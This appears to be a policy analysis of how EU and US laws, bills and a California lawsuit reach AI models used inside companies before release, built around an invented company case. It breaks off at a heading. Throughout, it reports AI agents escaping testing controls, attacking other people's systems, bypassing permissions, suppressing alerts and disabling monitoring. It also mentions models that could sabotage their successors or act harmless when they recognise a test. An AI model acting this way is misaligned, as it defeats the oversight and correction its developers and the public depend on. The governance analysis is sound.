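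The European Union regulates AI through its AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. The US federal government has no binding law of this kind, only an executive order, a voluntary accord and several bills. The table is current as of the start of December 2026.

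| Measure and status | Research and small experiments | Training and testing | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; the Code is voluntary) | Exempt | Partly exempt; signatories assess risk during training if they mean to sell the model | Disputed, but probably covered in most cases | Covered |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | Published safety plan; reports of critical incidents | Regular risk summaries; review before "extensive" use | Public report on the model |
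| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | No | As in California, plus registration | As in California | As in California |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | No | No | No | Government access for up to 30 days before other partners |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 (voluntary) | No specific duty | General promises | General promises | General promises |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | No | Safety assessments; an emergency order could halt development | An emergency order could halt it | Audits and incident reports |
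| American AI Security Act (House bill, in committee) | No | No, though reviewers would see information about training | No | Security review before release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, introduced September 2025) | No | Developers hand over code, data and parameters on request | Same duty, but hard to enforce | No release without compliance |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill in both houses) | Depends on what counts as advanced development | Paused until a new agency exists | Unclear | Ban on releasing superintelligence |

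### The AI Act's research exemptions

The AI Act exempts research in two ways. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing or development on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts the system or model itself, even once it is in use, if the developer made it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development.

Article 2(8) would clearly exempt the researcher's notes and her weekend experiment at Alder. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, by Matteo Pistillo, notes that it could also exempt all of planning, pre-training and post-training, or only some of these. On the broadest reading, it would exempt work on the checkpoint that exploited 19 security flaws.

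Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase seems to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, and in July OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated. Its lawyers could therefore argue that the attack on Hugging Face began as exempt testing.

The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) narrower. Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. An agent that writes training code for Alder's next commercial model would probably fall outside the exemption, since helping to build a product is one of its purposes.

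The Act defines neither scientific nor product research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, scientific AI research might include training a small model to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it. Finding a way to get more computation out of each chip would be product research.

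The analogy helps only up to a point, because no amount of computation obviously corresponds to a tonne of chemicals, and some purely scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous. Scientific research also has a broader meaning in the EU's data protection law, where it includes applied and privately funded work. Judging research by purpose alone raises the same difficulty as the Frascati categories, because a new learning method that someone tests out of curiosity may become the basis of the next product.

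It's also unclear how the exemption in Article 2(6) applies when a company builds a system purely for science around a general-purpose model. The article refers to "AI systems or AI models", so it might exempt the system but not the model inside it.

OpenAI's research prototype would have been a hard case. OpenAI never planned to release it, but customers would value its persistence and its ability to work with other agents, so a regulator could reasonably call its training product-oriented research. Even then, Article 2(8) might have exempted the work while staff were only testing the prototype.

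### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The case for coverage starts with Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". Alder, which is based in California, seems to do this if it gives its agent to engineers in a Dublin office.

But the Act applies to systems that companies put into service, and to general-purpose models only when companies place them on the market. A system combines a model with the software and permissions it needs to act. A coding agent is not obviously on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so the most relevant duties are those on its model. For the most capable models, these include assessing and reducing "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm.

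Recital 97 seems to close this gap. When a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Staff can hardly use a model for serious work without giving it tools and access to data, so this reading would cover nearly every general-purpose model in internal use. Pistillo adds that the European Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Excluding these models would also be odd, because the Act would then apply to a company's weaker, specialised systems but not to the general-purpose ones that could do more damage.

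One of the best arguments against coverage comes from the same recital, which states that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Alder could argue that repairing a nightly data job is such a process. That argument would be harder to make once the agent was training the next model Alder planned to sell.

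Article 3(63) also supports the companies, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. Most people would also take "placing on the market" to mean offering something to others. If the phrase included use by a company's own staff, it would mean almost the same as "putting into service", and legislators presumably had a reason for using both phrases.

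European courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let recitals override them. Pistillo relies on this rule to reject a wide reading of the research exemption that another recital might suggest, and a company could use the same rule against Recital 97.

The case for coverage still looks stronger, mainly because Article 3(11) mentions own use and nothing in the Act excludes internal use as such. Kwon and Casper also think most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company would be covered. Both papers treat the question as unsettled, and a company could make a respectable argument against coverage in court.

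Whether the Act applies would also depend largely on where the staff are. If only engineers in San Francisco used Alder's agent, Alder would not be putting it into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems elsewhere whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply if Alder sent the agent's research results to Dublin. A company that kept both the agent and its results in California might avoid the Act until release.

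### Assessing risk along the whole lifecycle

The Code of Practice can apply earlier, regardless of how the law treats internal use. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and to continue developing a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. A signatory that trains a powerful model to sell in Europe therefore cannot wait until launch to make its first assessment. The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training ends.

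According to Kwon and Casper, a signatory must re-evaluate a model when its training computation, the computation used to run it, or its tools and permissions cross set thresholds. That would suit Alder's agent well, because its danger depended heavily on its access to company systems. But signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk and decide whether a change has "materially undermined" their earlier safety argument. A company that retrains its agent every ten days could consider each change too small to matter, even if the agent is very different by the end of the year.

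Regulators would also learn less about an internal model than about a product. Kwon and Casper find that the Code requires detailed reports on a model when a company places it on the market. For a model that only staff use, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

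The lifecycle duty applies only to models within the Act's scope. A model that a company doesn't plan to sell, such as OpenAI's prototype or Anthropic's Model 2, is covered only if internal use brings it within the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack, was already on sale, so OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that the Act did not apply to it, at least if the company offered it in Europe.

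### California and New York

SB 53 applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law counts the computation the company intends to use, so it would apply to Alder from the day its large run began. Its duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SSI had no revenue, so these duties would not have applied to it, however capable its models were.

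A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. It has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. Kwon and Casper find nearly identical provisions in New York's RAISE Act, which covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

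The two states differ more on how officials find out who is covered and what has gone wrong. New York requires a large developer to register before developing or operating a frontier model there and to renew its registration every two years, while California has no register. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. In either state, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects certain whistleblowers, but New York's Act does not.

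The summaries are the most direct look that either state gets at internal use, but the developer sends them instead of its test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. A model could also begin internal use and go on sale in the three months between summaries. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* cites METR's finding that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

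Incident reports arrive sooner, but California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and it is disputable whether the agents' conduct met the test for deception. The attack, the worst known incident of 2026, may therefore not have required a report under the state's frontier AI law.

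### When is internal use "extensive"?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer to review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest either law comes to requiring clearance before internal use, but the company makes the decision and doesn't need the state's approval.

Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 20 engineers at Alder use the agent in its first month. In the second, the same 20 give it credentials for most of the company's data systems. In the third, 300 staff use it to tidy up documents and small programs. In the fourth, it writes much of the training code for the next model, with three people supervising. If "extensively" refers to the number of users, the duty starts in the third month, after the agent already has dangerous access. If it refers to access, the duty starts by the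 second month, and if it refers to the company's reliance on the agent, perhaps not until the fourth.

There may also be no single internal deployment decision to review. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes Anthropic's account that staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on".

Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could apply to a system based on whether the company relies on its work, whether it has access to sensitive systems, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Such a law would cover Alder's agent in the second month, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the system. They also mention an alternative, a limit on the total computation used to run a model. This is easier to verify, but it would treat a million harmless document edits as more serious than one change to the training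 code.

The number of state definitions may grow. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and a company that operates nationally could face several legal tests for the same internal model.

### Federal policy without compulsion

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a scheme under which developers can give the government early access to their most advanced models. MeriTalk reports that the government would have access for up to 30 days before a developer shared the model with other trusted partners. This helps find security flaws before a limited release, but by then training is over and staff may have used the model for weeks. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

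In September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In principle, a company could apply all of these measures from the first experiment, which would make the Accord broader than the order. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the Accord as nonbinding, so a company that applied the measures only to finished products would not be breaking any law.

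### Bills in Congress

The main federal bills would replace some of these promises with duties, but at different stages. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

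If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but a shortage of qualified reviewers could reduce the review to a 60-day wait. The bill seems to let the company use the model internally in the meantime. That would create the situation the AI Futures Project warned about, in which the public waits for a model while its developer uses it to build the next one.

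The FRONTIER Act would come closer to regulating internal use. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June 2026, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would require safety assessments, incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

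Few other proposals would let an official stop a company from using its own model, but the standard for doing so is very high. The July attack was serious but not obviously catastrophic. The Secretary would also have needed to know about it while it was happening, when even OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible.

The bill may change substantially before a vote. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override state laws only where they are less strict, so California or New York could impose stronger duties.

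The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is older and in one respect more intrusive. It would oblige developers of the largest models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and parameters on request. As written, this applies before release. But Kwon and Casper note that the arrangement is circular, because officials can request these materials only if they already know that a company has a model worth asking about. The bill would also forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as making a model available outside the company, so the ban would not cover a model kept inside it. A company could break the rule for years undetected unless an employee told someone.

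The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would intervene earliest. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the features that define superintelligence in the bill include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Present models already show some of both, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how strong an ability had to be and how many of the features a model needed. Pausing "advanced" development would also require deciding which research to stop and which to allow.

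None of these bills had become law by the start of December. They will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite found that AI and data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. That makes new rules more likely, but Trump can veto them, and he has promised not to "stifle" AI.

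### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what the company's agents did before release, without waiting for a law about testing. No court has ruled on the state's allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

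California also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the harm unsafe testing could cause businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

The suit is unusual because it concerns training and experimentation. The California Attorney General accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but objects that the company deliberately leaves them out at this earlier stage. The complaint also covers internal use. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI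 has described it as a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about no more than a third. IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 are losses of control that the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, but NPR reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation.

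California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks the return of unfairly obtained money or property, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but the orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter much more than the fines.

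CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and says it will keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed breaches of their own, but a problem that many companies share can still be unlawful.

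Perault, who would regulate the use of AI but not its development, might welcome much of this approach, because California is applying general law to a company after it caused harm. But a court order on how OpenAI must run its tests would, in effect, regulate development. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand by several attorneys general, who told the company in a letter to stop the testing behind the breach until it could show that such work was safe.

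The suit has weaknesses as a model for oversight. The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a company that promised nothing might be safer from it. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on such statements, but the court would have to weigh the danger of testing models at full strength against its value, and OpenAI can fairly say that developers need such tests to find out what a model can do. Liability also depends on someone tracing the harm to a company. Some bills, including the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act (both described by Crowell & Moring), would make that easier by giving victims of hacking by AI agents a specific right to sue.

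### What no listed law reaches

No rule now in force in the EU, California or New York requires a company to tell anyone about an idea or a small experiment. China's ethics review is the main exception. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might also affect early research, depending on how officials read it.

The frontier laws barely touch a wide range of work between small experiments and the largest training runs. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was below both California's threshold and the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to know that the model exists. Alder's 50 experiments would also fall outside the duties that depend on a single model's size.

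Companies in Europe and the United States have to assess risks and publish plans for larger models, but they don't need official approval to start a training run or give staff access to an internal model. Companies decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable under the Code of Practice and when use has become extensive under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would be an exception, but officials could issue it only in an extreme case that they had already heard about.

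In May 2026, OpenAI agents in training accessed the internet without permission, an incident that falls into this gap. Nobody was injured, and the company could describe the work as development rather than use. It is hard to find a provision in any of these laws that would clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company that month.

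## Why is research inside companies hard to oversee?

A new law could require companies to report incidents like the one at OpenAI in May. Officials would still have to know which companies to watch, understand the reports and find a way to check them, all of which is harder for research than for a product on sale.

### Scherer's four features

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that AI research would be hard to regulate in advance because it can be discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque.

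Scherer used "discreet" to mean that AI development needs little visible infrastructure. A nuclear plant needs land, heavy equipment and workers on site, so officials know where it is and who runs it. Scherer thought people could contribute to AI from a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. That no longer describes training a frontier model, for which Alder needed 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts. Large companies were already buying AI firms when Scherer wrote, and he noted that if computing power proved crucial, governments and big corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. But the small experiments that come before a large training run are still easy to hide.

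Research is "diffuse" when the people working on it are far apart and have no common employer. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes to it. Frontier companies now employ most of the people who train their models, so a regulator can more easily hold someone responsible.

"Discrete" parts, which different people design at different times without coordinating, are still a problem. Irregular, the contractor behind the faulty security tests, worked for several developers, and an inspector who looked only at Anthropic's own systems could have missed the fault. Scherer points out that courts have long divided liability among the makers of a car's parts. That helps victims after the harm is done, but finding the fault beforehand requires access to the contractor as well.

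The fourth feature, opacity, has worsened. Mechanics understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts work together, but Scherer worried about software whose owners keep the code secret. He suggested making companies publish it or limiting the liability of those that disclose more. Publishing code would achieve less today, because even a model's developers can't read its parameters as they would read a program.

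Scherer also expected companies to move research abroad if rules became too intrusive. A data centre is much harder to move than a small team, although a company can rent chips in another country. His account is therefore still a good argument against policing early research, but a weaker one against overseeing large training runs.

### The jurisdiction circle

An official normally shows that an activity falls under a law, then demands documents, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal models. To show that a law applies, the official may need to know how much computation a company used or what its model can do, but she can't demand that information until she has shown that the law applies.

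Suppose she hears a rumour that Alder has a model that can break into computer systems. She asks Alder how large the training run was, and its lawyers ask which law entitles her to know. California's law would apply if the run was meant to exceed 10²⁶ operations, but only Alder knows whether it was. If the model were on sale, she could buy access and test it, or read what customers said about it.

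New York's register is a partial remedy, because officials will at least know which large developers to ask. But they won't learn from it which internal models a company has or how capable those models are. It also adds little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are already known to build advanced AI. It would be most useful for a company that few people have heard of, but such a company may be too small to have to register.

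A stronger version would require companies to register each large training run and each internal model with access to sensitive systems. Kwon and Casper suggest penalties that could support this requirement, including fines that rise with a company's revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Enforcing these penalties would still depend on someone discovering the misrepresentation.

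California sued OpenAI under general laws that don't depend on the size of a training run, but the state says it still could not get the information it wanted. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, which outnumbered those it had made public. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively. A judge can settle such a dispute, but the company may have replaced the models in question by then.

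### Small changes between reports

A company can also change a model greatly between reports. The quarterly summaries that California and New York require can omit these changes, because each company decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, so its abilities may be substantially different by March.

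The table shows how this could happen at Alder. In this invented case, Alder counts a change as material if it lets the agent exploit at least five more of the 40 known security flaws.

| Date | Change to the agent | Flaws exploited | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the January assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | None; Alder does a full assessment | 19 | – | – |
| 25 January | More training on Alder's own code | 21 | 2 | 2 |
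| 14 February | A new tool for searching code | 23 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 March | Permission to call on a second agent | 25 | 2 | 6 |
| 26 March | Training on its own successful repairs | 27 | 2 | 8 |

No single change reaches five, so Alder never does a new assessment. At the end of March it honestly sends the state a summary of the January assessment, which describes an agent that nobody uses any more. If Alder had compared the agent with the January version instead of measuring each change separately, the agent would have exceeded the limit on 6 March. A regulator could require that comparison without knowing anything about Alder's agent, though it would also need to stop companies from setting the limit too high.

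Copying AI systems makes oversight harder. Kwon and Casper note that one internal system can "fork" into several, which staff then adapt for different purposes. If Alder made eight versions for eight teams, an assessor would have eight agents to test individually and 28 pairs that might behave differently together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so testing a single agent could have missed part of the danger.

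Kwon and Casper consider several alternatives to holding assessments on fixed dates. New abilities, new high-stakes uses or a pattern of troubling incidents could trigger an assessment. Companies could also keep a continuous record of changes and test results for inspectors. The record seems the better basis, because an inspector could use it to check whether the company had overlooked a trigger. But keeping it would burden the company, and inspectors would need enough expertise to understand it.

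### Trade secrets and publication

Companies have good reasons to keep some of their research secret. Kwon and Casper accept that models, the methods used to build them and even the methods used to test them require large investments. If a company gives this information to a regulator, rivals might obtain it through a leak, a break-in or a law on public access to government records.

Leading companies used to publish more of their research. Google described the transformer in full in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the same information for GPT-4, along with the model's design and the amount of computation, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait before publishing some of its papers on generative AI.

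These cases show that companies have become more secretive about their most valuable methods, but not that they publish fewer papers overall. Companies still publish a good deal of safety research, and DeepSeek explained how to build a reasoning model when OpenAI would not.

An overseer sometimes needs to know what a company most wants to hide. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which staff can read for signs of misbehaviour. A new design, or architecture, could let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, which might make the model better at its work and harder to monitor. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's but told its own employees not to share model architectures, because of the risk of leaks.

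An assessor could avoid part of this problem by measuring how well people can monitor a model, without describing its design. OpenAI has already published some tests of this kind, as it mentions in a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A regulator could require the results for every internal model with access to important systems. The regulator would not learn from them about a less readable design that the company had only begun to explore, but would see the problem once there was a model to test.

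For more detailed secrets, Kwon and Casper point to banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where regulators see confidential information without making it public. An AI regulator could do the same with secure offices and strict rules on who sees what. These safeguards are expensive to set up, and a government office holding several AI companies' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. Inspectors could reduce that risk by examining the most sensitive material on each company's premises and leaving it there.

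### Too few people to check

Even with full access, a regulator needs staff who can understand what they see. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records for misbehaviour, it relied heavily on AI to read them. At one minute per record, the reading would have taken a person about 4,500 working years. A government would also have to use AI for most of the reading, and its staff would have to know when not to trust the results.

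In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures predate the incidents of 2026, and both bodies may have grown since. But OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, more than 50 times the British institute's annual budget, and a regulator would have to watch other companies too.

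Suppose five companies each produce a new version of one internal model every ten days, or about 180 versions a year in total. If two specialists spent two weeks on routine checks of each version, the work would occupy roughly 16 people full-time, which the British institute could probably manage. But companies have many more than one model each, and the same specialists would also have to investigate incidents, design tests and read safety cases. A regulator would therefore have to study a few versions closely and rely on automated tests for the rest.

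Scherer expected legislatures to be poor at this kind of work. Legislators depend on hearings and lobbyists for technical advice, and usually only the members of one committee hear the experts. He thought legislatures should set the goals and leave the details to an agency, which can hire specialists and investigate on its own initiative. That is sensible, but it assumes the agency can recruit those specialists.

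A regulator could pay for more staff by charging the companies it oversees. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. If AI companies paid a fee for each large training run, the regulator's income would grow with its workload, at least as long as companies kept doing large runs. But the fees could make the regulator reluctant to upset the companies that fund it, so it would be safer for the law to set the fees in advance and require payment whether or not a model passes.

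### What insiders may report

Because outsiders see so little, they often depend on employees to tell them when something is wrong. Kwon and Casper call whistleblower protections essential, since an insider may be the only reliable source of information about a violation. But they note that an insider has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and risk her career even if the law protects her.

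SB 53's special protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". At Alder, this would probably include a safety team member who read the logs and found that the agent had bypassed its permissions. It would probably not include the engineer whose data job the agent had fixed, although he was best placed to notice first. It also would not cover the researcher who had the original idea, unless managing such risks was part of her job.

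Covered employees may report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the frontier AI law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and update them monthly on the investigation.

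The episode with Alder's login system might not qualify, because it harmed nobody and the law's threshold for catastrophic risk is very high. The employee would have a better case if Alder had broken its published safety plan. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but mainly when they report suspected violations of the law, and much of what worries people about AI research is legal.

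SB 53's list of recipients also omits journalists and independent evaluators such as METR, who may be among those an employee would most want to tell.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by giving material to an outside safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

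The dispute began over whether people would still be able to read a model's reasoning. The Wall Street Journal reports that Balesni drafted a proposal over the summer for companies to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He says OpenAI gave him permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, talked to Greenblatt through the company's messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

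On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". The company began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

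OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns. Its statement in Financial Express describes "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed in an open letter. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claims that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also says it agrees with the researchers about preserving people's ability to monitor models and is committed to bringing in outside assessors.

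The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replies that "talking to METR was my job" and says he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor agents' thinking. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

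Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

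Neither side has published enough evidence to settle this. A company can reasonably investigate a leak about an unreleased design, and disappearing messages remove evidence that might have proved either side right. But the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons, so other employees can't easily tell which conversations would put their jobs at risk. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If he is right, overseers may learn less from OpenAI's staff, even if all three dismissals were justified.

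SB 53 might not have helped the researchers much. They worked on safety or alignment, so they could plausibly argue that the law covered them, and it might protect warnings they gave executives about a catastrophic risk. It would not protect them for sending the same warnings to METR or Redwood Research.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Lawmakers could go further by adding approved assessors to the list of people employees may report to, and by requiring companies to provide a secure channel that keeps a copy of every message. The copies could show whether an employee had revealed a trade secret, and so protect those who hadn't. Employees would probably say little if their managers could read everything, so an independent body would have to hold the copies and open them only in a formal dispute.

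## Can evaluators placed inside companies provide oversight?

Employees would have less need to contact outsiders if outside evaluators already worked inside the company. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. How much oversight these evaluators can provide depends on which models they see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

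### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators have often tested a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for dangers that arise during internal use, such as a model sabotaging its successor. Transformer describes how a model could do this by changing a few numbers in an experiment or hiding an inconvenient result. A tester who received the successor months later would have no reason to suspect sabotage.

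Many risks also depend on how a company handles a model. An evaluator can question a model for weeks without learning whether the company monitors every copy in use. And a deceptive model could appear harmless when it recognises a test, so Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

Companies sometimes let outsiders test a model before it is finished. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, and outside groups tested GPT-5 for scheming and skill at cyberattacks, among other things. But someone who tests a checkpoint from outside sees little of how the company trained it or what staff do with it.

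Apollo Research claims that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is clearly right about the research prototype, which OpenAI had no reason to test for release. The claim is less certain for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A tester who gave that model an impossible task, with its safeguards weakened, might have found that it would attack other people's computers.

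An embedded evaluator could instead follow a model through training, which Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment. The evaluator examines the model's checkpoints, its recorded attempts at tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Tests of a finished model cannot show how a company responded to warnings such as those OpenAI had in May.

### What earlier access revealed

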